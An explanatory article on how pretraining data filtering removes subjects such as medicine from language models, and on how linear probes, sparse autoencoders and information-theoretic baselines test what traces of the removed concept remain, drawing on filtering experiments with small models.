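# Linear probes and feature searches for concepts that data filtering was meant to remove

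## What filtering removes, and how probes and feature searches look for what is left

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen content from a language model's training text before training starts. Developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and most of what the model can do afterwards comes from that text. A developer who does not want a model to help with biological weapons can therefore remove the relevant text. A model trained on what remains is a *filtered model*. To see what the filter did, researchers compare this model with an *unfiltered twin*, which has the same design and training except that its data is unfiltered. The subject or behaviour that the filter targets is the *forget domain*, and everything else is the *retain domain*.

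The obvious way to check whether filtering worked is to test the model on the removed subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of small models, and their largest filtered models scored at about chance on medical exam questions. Yet a simple classifier that took the models' internal activity as input could still tell medical words from other words, almost as well as it could with matching models trained on unfiltered data. This does not necessarily mean the filter failed. A model may recognise medical words without knowing medicine, much as someone who cannot read Hungarian may still recognise a page of it. Interpreting this result depends on what the filter removes and what the classifier detects.

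### Three ways to filter

The coarsest filters drop whole documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one for text on biology related to bioweapons. They used a language model to compile a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers. The filter keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which is about nine documents in ten. A small trained classifier scores the rest, and the filter drops those that score above a threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more blocklist terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

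That is wasteful where only a sentence offends. An article on hydroponic farming may mention E. coli once, in passing, and a document filter has to keep or lose all of it. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens, in two ways. One is *loss masking*. During training the model gives a probability to each actual next token x_t, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) adds up a penalty for each token, which is larger the less probable the model made it. Loss masking multiplies each penalty by a number m_t, which is 0 for forget-domain tokens and 1 for all others:

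L = − Σ m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The model still receives the masked tokens as input, but training no longer pushes it to produce them. In the other method, *replacement*, the developers overwrite each forget-domain token with a placeholder and also mask the loss there, so the model never receives the original token.

Developers of current models also use filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated filters that detect, remove or redact sexual content and personal data. It is harder to find out how well such filters work. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering did not explain precisely what they had removed or how they had judged the result.

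### Why traces remain

Every filter relies on some method of deciding what belongs to the forget domain, and that method makes mistakes. On test documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught about 98% of the target text, but in the harder of two test sets, more than half of what it flagged did not belong to the forget domain. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels were also noisy. A developer can lower the threshold to catch more of the forget domain, but this also removes more of the retain domain.

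Passing references get through even when the filter works as designed. The two-term rule keeps a document that names one pathogen once. Even small amounts of remaining text can matter. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from stray French sentences in its English training documents.

Filtering also leaves related subjects in the corpus. If a developer removes medicine, biology remains, with much of the same vocabulary and many of the same mechanisms. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) argue more generally in *DETER* that the filtered corpus still contains text that teaches the forget domain along with things the developer wants to keep, so filtering more aggressively removes more of both. Filters also sort text by topic, but the text that most improves an ability may not be about that ability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier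 may therefore miss highly influential tokens.

Where traces of a filtered concept remain depends on the type of filter. A document filter leaves them in the documents it keeps. Loss masking leaves the forget-domain words in the input, where the model can use them to predict the permitted words that follow, so training can still shape how the model represents them. Replacing the words with a placeholder prevents this but keeps the surrounding text. It is not hard to work out what sort of word is missing from "she stayed in bed for a week with [placeholder]".

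### Activations and the linear probe

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the model's *activations*. The largest model that Rathi and Radford trained has 32 layers, and each vector has 2,048 numbers. The numbers result from training, and nobody assigns them meanings. But they reflect context, so "virus" has different vectors in an article about influenza and in one about computer security.

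A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describe the standard procedure. For a filtered model and the subject of medicine it runs like this:

1. Collect texts and label them, 1 for medical and 0 for anything else, with roughly equal numbers of each. The labels can apply to whole texts or to single tokens.
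2. Run the texts through the model, whose own weights stay frozen, and record the activation vector h at one layer.
3. Fit a vector of weights w and a single number b so that sigmoid(w·h + b) comes as close as possible to the labels. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number x into the range from 0 to 1, so that the output can serve as a probability.
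4. Measure accuracy on held-out texts, which played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat at other layers and keep the best one. The texts for this choice should differ from those for the final score, or the score will flatter the probe.

The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a given h lies. The probe is kept linear because a more flexible classifier might learn the distinction itself from partial information, which would make its success weaker evidence about the model.

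Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 5% of tokens are medical, a classifier that labels every token non-medical is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that the classifier flags). The blocklist above has 44% precision and 98% recall on the harder test set, which gives an F1 of 0.61. Another common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two classes gives 1.

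When a probe beats chance, the information it was trained to predict is *decodable* from the activations, but the model may not use it. Probes can be computed in the same way but trained on different labels, and the labels determine what success means. A *topic probe* separates medical from non-medical text. A *within-domain probe* makes distinctions inside the forget domain, for example between neurology and infectious disease. An *answer probe* separates correct answers to a question from incorrect ones.

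Probes are also useful for building filters. Rathi and Radford's token classifier is a linear probe fitted to the activations of small auxiliary models on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents. They produced the labels using feature search, the other main tool for looking inside a model.

### Sparse autoencoders and the search for a feature

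Unlike a probe, which can only find what its user has labels for, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. This second network rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Single entries of h are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things, but if the model stores concepts as directions that span many entries, a good dictionary could recover those directions.

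The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a code z from the activation:

z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

Here W_in and b_in are learned weights, and σ is a simple function, typically one that sets negative numbers to zero. The code is several times longer than h, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any given token, which is why it is called sparse. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

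ĥ = W_out z

Each column of W_out is a direction in activation space and belongs to one entry of z. Together, the entry and its direction make up a *feature*. The decoder multiplies the directions of the active features by their strengths and adds them up. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over the activations from a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, and it pushes the SAE to get by with few features; λ sets how hard it pushes. As Barez and colleagues explain, there is a loophole. The SAE could make every entry of z small and every column of W_out long, which lowers the penalty without switching any feature off. Developers usually close it by fixing the length of the columns at 1. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries of the code.

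After training, the features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers gather the passages on which it is most active and have a language model describe what those passages have in common. The label is a guess based on examples, and some labels are poor.

Researchers then search the labels for one concept. Rathi and Radford started from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model, with about 16,000 features at layer 31. They had one language model describe each feature and another decide which descriptions were medical, and they discarded features whose descriptions scored badly on an automatic check. About 600 features remained, ranging from one for "references to health and medical information" to one for research data on a single drug, Galafold. Because a broad health feature may also fire on ordinary biochemistry, they counted a token as medical only if it strongly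 activated at least two of the 600, and then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity. With this last step, the search can pick up all of "insert the catheter", where a keyword list would find only "catheter".

They ran this search on an unfiltered model to label data. To look for a concept in a filtered model, a researcher would train an SAE on that model's activations, then search the feature labels or check which features activate on forget-domain text, ideally comparing the results with those from the unfiltered twin. The researcher would still need to check any matching feature against the passages behind its label. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, since the SAE may lack a separate feature for something the model does represent.

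### Recognising, knowing, doing and being inclined

"The model has the concept" can mean several things. The weakest is that the model recognises the domain, meaning that its activations differ in some regular way between text inside the domain and text outside it. A topic probe tests only this. Knowing facts about the domain is more demanding, since a model can recognise that a passage is about a tropical disease without representing which insect carries it.

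Being able to carry out a task takes more than knowing facts about it. O'Brien and colleagues measured their filter with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to bioweapons. They note that it covers factual knowledge and not the ability to cause harm, which may also require handling images or using tools. It is an imperfect test even of factual knowledge, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They therefore also used versions of the test that make such guessing harder.

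A model's inclination to do something is separate from its ability to do it. A model may be able to write an insulting message but hardly ever do so, and training a model to refuse requests targets this inclination. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works on precise facts, which a model learns from a small part of its training text, and works much less well on tendencies such as toxicity, which take no special knowledge to display. Their hypothesis would explain why their results looked better than those of other groups that had filtered toxic text.

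### Absent and suppressed abilities

A model can fail at a task because the ability it needs is *absent* or *suppressed*. An absent ability is one the model never acquired and would have to learn from new data. A suppressed ability is one the model acquired but does not show, and a small change can bring it back.

Filtering aims to keep knowledge out of a model, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually only suppress it. The same is often true of *unlearning*, which is further training of a finished model intended to remove knowledge it already has. Unlearning is attractive because it avoids retraining the model from scratch, as *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes, but much of the knowledge tends to remain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) used a small decoder trained on the activations of unlearned language models and found that current methods mostly make the output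 stage insensitive to the sensitive content, which remains in the activations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found something similar in image classifiers, where several methods stopped a network from ever naming a class of images correctly, but a linear probe could still identify that class.

For someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, whether an ability is suppressed or absent matters more than the exam score. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the ability is only suppressed, a little further training may restore it, even by accident. O'Brien and colleagues undid one suppression method by fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. If the ability is absent, an attacker has to supply the missing material. That can be expensive (the data and questions behind WMDP cost over $200,000 to make), though a relevant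 passage in the prompt may sometimes be enough. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, a plain-language companion to the paper, argues for absence on the grounds that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals, is not much help with a subject the model never learned. A developer that keeps the weights private depends less on the ability being absent, because it can monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

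A topic probe can succeed on both an unlearned model and a filtered one, so it does not separate the two cases. Retraining comes closer, although it measures how much training a model needs to recover and does not give a clear yes or no. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studies models trained on protein sequences instead of sentences, counts a filtered model as recovered once it matches its unfiltered counterpart on a given measure. It reports the computation required and the cost of the processor time in dollars. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens of medical text needed to bring a filtered model's predictions on such text up to the level of its unfiltered counterpart.

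## What it proves, in theory, that a concept can be read from activations

Suppose a topic probe on a filtered model identifies medical passages with 95% accuracy. The passages were already about medicine, so a classifier with no access to the model might have done nearly as well by looking at the words. To learn anything about the filter, the researcher has to work out how much of the 95% comes from the text and how much from what training did to the network.

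### The concept is already in the input

Information theory makes the problem precise. The entropy H(T) of a label T measures how uncertain the label is, in bits. A label that is "medical" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known, then the *mutual information* between the two is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A model computes its activations R only from the text S. Under the *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem, computing on data cannot add information about anything outside the data, so the activations can carry at most as much information about T as the text does, or I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

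In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued that the two quantities are equal. They worked with BERT, an early Google language model, and assumed that no two sentences give it identical activations, so some function can turn the activations back into the sentence. Applying the inequality to this reverse step shows that S can hold no more information about T than R does. Their examples concern grammar, but the argument works for any label and any network that keeps sentences apart. By this measure, a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart hold the same amount of information about whether a passage is medical. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would give insight into language but not into the model's representations.

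*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves injectivity, which earlier work had called a mild assumption without proving it, for the transformer design that most current language models share. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. For any two different prompts, the distance between their activations at the last token is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has probability 0 of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, which rules out the first case, so random starting weights keep the prompts apart with probability 1. They then show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot move the weights into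 the thin set in any finite number of steps.

The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tried. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from the activations at one layer by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. Someone could also deliberately break injectivity by giving two tokens the same starting vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because many of their components map different vectors to the same output. They are invertible only if the inputs are restricted, for instance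 to real sequences of tokens, as they are when someone probes a model with ordinary text.

The theorem is awkward for studies of filtered models because it already holds before training. A network with random weights preserves a medical passage as completely as a trained model does. Even a word that the filter kept out of training reaches the model as a string of tokens, each with its own starting vector. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a probe's failure cannot be due to missing information. By the same reasoning, a successful probe is not interesting merely because it shows that the information is present.

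### Ease of extraction

Models can differ in how easy the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of an intercepted coded message. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone else until the code is broken. By the data-processing inequality, decryption cannot increase that mutual information, yet it is obviously worth doing.

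Their *predictive V-information* measures what a limited observer can get. V is the set of predictors that the observer may use. Each predictor f takes in the activations r and gives a probability f[r](t) to each possible label t. The uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best predictor in the set:

H_V(T | R) = the smallest average of −log f[r](t) over all f in V

H_V(T) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The V-information from R to T is the difference:

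I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and measures what a linear probe can extract if V contains only linear classifiers. For instance, with balanced labels H_V(T) is 1 bit, so if the best linear probe has an average penalty of 0.3 bits on new text, the activations supply 0.7 bits of usable information. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase as a network processes its input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a case in which a representation holds a lot of information about a label, but in such a nonlinear form that a simple predictor can extract little of it.

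Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters, and they urge others to define it rigorously. Their own measurements illustrate why it matters. They trained probes to label parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT cannot do worse in theory, because its activations also identify the word, but the probes got more information from BERT in only five of the languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data.

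There is some theory about why training should make concepts easy to read with a linear probe. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text as the product of hidden concepts c, which influence both the context x and the next token. They then ask what a network must compute if it predicts the next token perfectly. Under several assumptions, chiefly that the tokens are varied enough and that the text nearly determines the concepts behind it, the activations at the last layer are approximately

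f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = c_i | x)]_i + b

The bracket lists the log-probability of each possible combination of concepts given the context, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The activations therefore encode concept probabilities linearly, so a linear probe can find them. However, the result applies to concepts that shaped the training text. For a model trained on filtered text, it gives reason to expect a linear trace of medicine only to the extent that medicine still affects which words follow which in the remaining documents.

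Whether a given amount of V-information is impressive depends on what the same kind of predictor could manage without the trained model. A conditional version, which *Data Checklist* (2024) uses to test datasets, builds the comparison in. If B is some baseline description of the text, such as its word counts, then

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

is what the activations add for an observer who already has B.

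### Controls and baselines

One worry is that the probe itself learns the task from its labelled examples, with the activations serving merely to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. A *control task* gives every distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. For a medical probe, "catheter" might come out as non-medical and "Tuesday" as medical. A probe can only do well on such a task by memorising the words one at a time. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

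selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Accuracy alone would have hidden this difference, and it can also mislead when researchers compare layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation.

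Pimentel and colleagues dispute this. They see no difference between learning a task from a representation and finding the task's information in it, and they object to penalising memorisation because it is part of how people learn words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a more practical problem. Its probing method scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, so by selectivity it looked like the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that a representation may help with the control task even though the labels are random.

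In newer work, the control targets the specific shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. Activations from early positions help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes beat the within-position shuffle by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. For medical text, the suspected shortcut might be the length of the passage or the website it came from.

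*Minimum description length* probing measures the effort needed to extract a property as well as the probe's accuracy. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first batch of labels uncompressed. Both people train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, then repeat this for each later batch, retraining on all the labels sent so far. If the property is easy to extract, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the message is short. The message is long if the probe has to memorise the labels, even when its final accuracy is high. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that this method avoids tuning probe settings by hand, which selectivity requires.

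These methods test the probe, but a researcher studying a filtered model also needs a baseline for the model. An untrained network of the same design shows how well the probe can score from the architecture alone. That score can be well above chance, because injectivity holds for random weights. The gap between trained and untrained networks tends to be clearer when the probe has few training examples, a result that Hewitt and Liang credit to Zhang and Bowman. Testing on medical words absent from the probe's training set should help for a similar reason, since random vectors give the probe little basis for linking an unfamiliar drug name to familiar ones.

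A *bag-of-words* classifier takes as input only how often each word occurs in a passage. Its accuracy shows how much of the task can be done from vocabulary alone. Only a comparison with the unfiltered twin, a model trained the same way but without the data filter, isolates the filter's effect. A large gap in probe accuracy between the twin and the filtered model is evidence that the removed text contributed to the representation. A small gap means either that the filter changed little or that the task was too easy to reveal a change.

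### Probes against text baselines

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, ran such a comparison on four ordinary, unfiltered models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They labelled user requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation or other processing, and whether they ask for a change in the world, such as a booking. They trained linear probes on activations from just before the model starts its reply, using 1,600 requests. They also trained three text classifiers on the same requests. One used counts of words and word pairs, another added short strings of characters, and the third used sentence vectors from E5, a separate network trained to summarise text as vectors.

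On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes got all three labels right between 92.5% and 94.8% of the time. Most of that accuracy was available without the models, since word counts alone reached 83.3% and the best text classifier reached 86.0%.

Choo and colleagues then tested the probes and text classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording, which one language model wrote and which passed checks by another. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title makes it seem necessary to check live inventory, but the request contains the answer. The probes' scores fell to 58.2–62.3% and the text classifiers' to 35.9–38.6%, so the probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 6–9 percentage points to about 20 or more. The activations therefore contained usable information that the text classifiers lacked, although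 the probes' drop of more than 30 points suggests that they had also relied on surface wording. Choo and colleagues regard the misleading requests as a targeted stress test.

The equivalent for a filtered model would be a set of passages whose vocabulary doesn't match their topic, such as a clinical case told in everyday words and a film review full of hospital terms.

### Correlated features

A probe can also go wrong when the concept is plainly there, by using other features even though the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for activations that split neatly into concept features and other features, where the other features also predict the label for the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. A probe trained to maximise its margin,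 meaning the distance from its decision boundary to the closest examples, will then put some weight on the other features. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if training goes on long enough.

Two invented features show why. Let p measure medical content and m formality. One medical passage is borderline but formal, at (p, m) = (1, 1), and another is strongly medical but chatty, at (3, −1). Two non-medical passages are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only p and a probe that weights p and m equally both classify all four correctly. The first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of √2 (about 1.41), so training favors the second. But the second probe classifies a legal contract at (−1, 2) as medical, while the first correctly classifies it as non-medical.

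The reverse case, in which a probe succeeds even though the model doesn't represent the concept, is probably more troubling for filtered models. When Kumar and colleagues used a training method meant to remove a concept from a classifier's representation, a probe's accuracy on that concept levelled off above 50%, at a level that depended on how strongly the concept correlated with the classifier's main task. They explain that this would happen even if the removal had worked, because the features needed for the main task still predict the concept. Likewise, if formality matches the medical label in 80% of a researcher's test passages, a probe could reach 80% accuracy on a model that represents formality and nothing about medicine.

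As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues test the probe on examples where the correlation breaks, which for the medical probe are informal medical passages and formal non-medical ones. They compare its accuracy there with that of a clean probe, trained on a subset where the correlated property never varies, such as formal passages only. The *spuriousness score* is |1 − (probe's accuracy) / (clean probe's accuracy)|. A probe with 63% accuracy on these passages, against 90% for the clean one, would score 0.3. This method requires the researcher to have thought of the correlated property beforehand. The proof also assumes a much tidier representation than real models have, though Kumar and colleagues saw the predicted failures of concept removal in experiments on real text without that assumption.

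### Carrying information and using it

Even if a probe passes all these checks, philosophers of cognitive science would still distinguish between a state that carries information about something and a state that represents it for the system's own use. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behaviour related to the feature that holds up when circumstances change a little; and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

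His example is a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. For someone finding their way around the city, it represents only the streets, because nothing they do depends on the ink. A probe on a filtered model may likewise detect information that the model doesn't use. The probe isn't part of the model, and the researcher trains it on labels that the model never had, so its success doesn't show that any later layer uses the direction it finds.

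Choo and colleagues' results give an idea of how far decoding and behaviour can diverge. Their probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 94.0% of ordinary requests, while the model itself got 68.0% when asked to classify the requests in words. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt contained four. They say they did not test whether the models use the decoded information when choosing a tool, which would require changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

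A probe can still provide evidence that a model represents a concept. If it predicts labels on new text, it has established a correlation between the activations and those labels, which is Yetman's first condition. If it also outperforms a probe on an untrained network and a good text baseline, training is the likely source of the advantage. A linear probe's success is also some evidence for the second condition, because the next layer of a transformer begins by multiplying its input by matrices and so could pick up a property that the probe can read. Pimentel and colleagues similarly concede that a simple probe may reveal whether information has a structure that later parts of a system could use. Yetman leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still count as a representation.

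### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has filtered medicine out of a model's training data, and a researcher trains three linear probes on the model: a topic probe, a within-domain probe and an answer probe. She trains the same probes on the model's twin, which had unfiltered training data, and on an untrained network of the same design. She also trains a classifier on word counts. Each test set has 2,000 items with two equally common labels, so guessing scores 50%.

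| Input to the classifier | Medical or other text | Neurology or infectious disease | Right or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88% | 84% | 53% |
| Untrained network | 85% | 79% | 51% |
| Filtered model | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| Unfiltered twin | 96% | 93% | 72% |

The topic probe's 94% accuracy is 44 points better than guessing. Word counts alone account for 38 of those points, which leaves 6, or about a seventh. The probe beats the untrained network by 9 points. The result looks better when measured by errors, because using the filtered model's activations instead of word counts halves the error rate, from 12% to 6%. With 2,000 test items, a 6-point difference is far too large to be chance.

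Subtracting accuracies is a rough method because the two classifiers may succeed on different passages. Training a third classifier on word counts and activations together is better, and comes closer to measuring conditional V-information. If it scores 95% and word counts alone score 88%, the activations add 7 points.

On topic, the unfiltered twin beats word counts by 8 points, and the filtered model keeps most of that advantage. It keeps little of the twin's advantage in the other two columns, so the topic result alone might understate the filter's effect. In the second column, the twin beats word counts by 9 points and the filtered model by only 2, which is within the range of chance for a test of this size. In the third, the twin leads by 19 points and the filtered model by 1.

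The topic probe could support the claim that the filtered model recognises medical text and that training on other subjects helped it do so. The traces that filters leave behind would be enough to explain this, even if the model knew no medical facts.

A within-domain probe could support a stronger conclusion, since separating neurology from infectious disease requires some structure inside the removed subject. But words like "seizure" and "antibiotic" reveal the label, which is why word counts reach 84%. The researcher therefore needs a new text baseline for every new set of labels. Passages that avoid such words would make a harder and more informative test.

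An answer probe comes closest to testing knowledge. In the strict sense of mutual information, the text already contains the correctness of an answer, because the question and proposed answer together determine it. But a reader who does not know the subject cannot extract it, and neither can a linear probe tested on new questions, unless the model supplies the knowledge or the answers contain some giveaway. Answer length is such a giveaway in WMDP-Bio, so the text baseline matters here as well. If the filtered model had scored 70% in the third column, with word counts at 53%, that would have been good evidence that it had learned medical facts despite the filter, though not that it could treat a patient. Its actual score of 54% is weaker evidence that the facts are absent, because a linear probe can miss information that is stored in another form.

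## Probing models trained without medical text

The most direct evidence on what a topic probe finds in a filtered model comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained models with and without medical text, tested what the filtered ones could no longer do, and fitted probes to the same models. The probe scores can therefore be compared with a measured loss of ability.

### The experiment

The models follow a modernised version of GPT-2's design and come in six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford trained four versions of each size on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. One version was unfiltered, and the other three each used one of document filtering, loss masking or replacement (which they call token removal). All four versions of a given size share the same architecture and training settings. O'Brien and colleagues did the same with their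 own 6.9-billion-parameter models, and note that this allows causal claims about a filter because only the data can explain a difference between the models.

Medicine stands in for more dangerous subjects, such as weapons biology. Models this small would do poorly on weapons biology even if trained on it, so filtering it out would make no measurable difference. They can, however, score above chance on medical exams. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on those exams. It covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology, neurology and infectious disease, but leaves out psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, childcare, and any biochemistry or genetics without a medical purpose. Biology is the subject in the retain domain closest to medicine, so an imprecise filter does the most damage there.

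Most of the web pages contain medical words. According to the token classifier, only about 23% of documents have no medical tokens, 37% are more than a tenth medical, and the rest have a few. The document classifier flags 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those are not medical. If the filter drops exactly that 18%, at least 59% of the original documents stay in the corpus with some medical words in them. The training data of a document-filtered model therefore still contains plenty of medical vocabulary. A model trained with replacement sees far less of it, mostly words that the token classifier missed.

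This difference appears in the trade-off between medicine and biology. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both classifiers to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering did less damage to biology prediction.

### What the filtered models could not do

The headline result is a *compute slowdown*. Suppose a filtered model, trained with an amount of computation C_f, ends up with a certain loss on medical text. Rathi and Radford plot loss against computation for the unfiltered models and read off C_b, the computation with which an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss. The slowdown is

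C_f / C_b

For the largest models, the ratio was over 7,000 with replacement and around 30 with document filtering. If developers increase the training text in proportion to model size, computation grows with roughly the square of the number of parameters. These ratios then mean that the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with replacement predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered one about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

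The slowdown also grew with model size for both kinds of filter. Larger filtered models predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved less with size than unfiltered models did, so they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. In a separate set of runs with up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford began loss masking partway through training. Waiting until 40% of the way through made the masking about ten times less effective.

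Loss on medical text may overstate how much knowledge filtering removed. Under loss masking and replacement, a word that the classifier always marks as medical is never the correct next token during training, so the model learns to give it a very low probability. The model's loss on medical text would then be high even if it had learned the facts. Tests that don't require the model to produce medical words avoid this problem.

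Multiple-choice exams are one such test, because the model only has to give a letter. Rathi and Radford used MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, which is based on the American medical licensing exam. They first fine-tuned the models on 122,000 ordinary reading and science questions in the same format. This raised accuracy on held-out ordinary questions from 23% to 66%, so without it a score at chance on the medical exams would have meant little. The filtered models scored near chance on both medical exams. Their scores on other subjects held up, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering, so they had not become bad at exams in general. The pattern was much the same when Rathi and Radford instead counted the answer text to which a model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

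A model that knows a little about medicine can score near chance on an exam, just like one that knows nothing. For a finer test, Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat and gave them questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of health queries that people type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged whether each reply was correct, relevant and in fluent English. The paper gives two sets of figures for the effect of token filtering. The main text reports that replies were ten times less likely to be correct and four times less likely to be relevant or coherent, while a figure caption gives a factor of up to twenty for correctness and three for relevance and coherence. The phrase "up to" might explain the difference in the correctness figures, if the two token-filtering methods had different effects, but it cannot explain the other difference,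 where the caption has the smaller number. Tenfold is the safer figure for correctness. Document filtering had a milder effect.

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models produce medical words when a prompt contains them, but almost always misuse them. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models gave answers that referred to temperature. The document-filtered model answered that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. The model trained with loss masking correctly described Covid as a virus, but also as occurring at temperatures below freezing. The models had evidently learned the everyday sense of "cold" but not the medical one. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a muddled answer about contaminated food, which is a real source of botulism. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media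 as causes.

### The topic probe and the within-domain probe

Rathi and Radford fitted a linear probe to each model to separate medical from non-medical tokens, using 2.05 million labelled tokens and trying every layer. Probes on filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on their unfiltered counterparts. The gap was clearest in small models trained with token filtering, and it shrank as model size increased.

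As the models get larger, filtering puts them further behind their unfiltered counterparts at predicting medical text, but the difference between them on the topic probe shrinks. If the probe were a rough measure of medical ability, both gaps would grow. Someone who had only the probe results might conclude that filtering stops working at scale, when measured by compute slowdown it works better.

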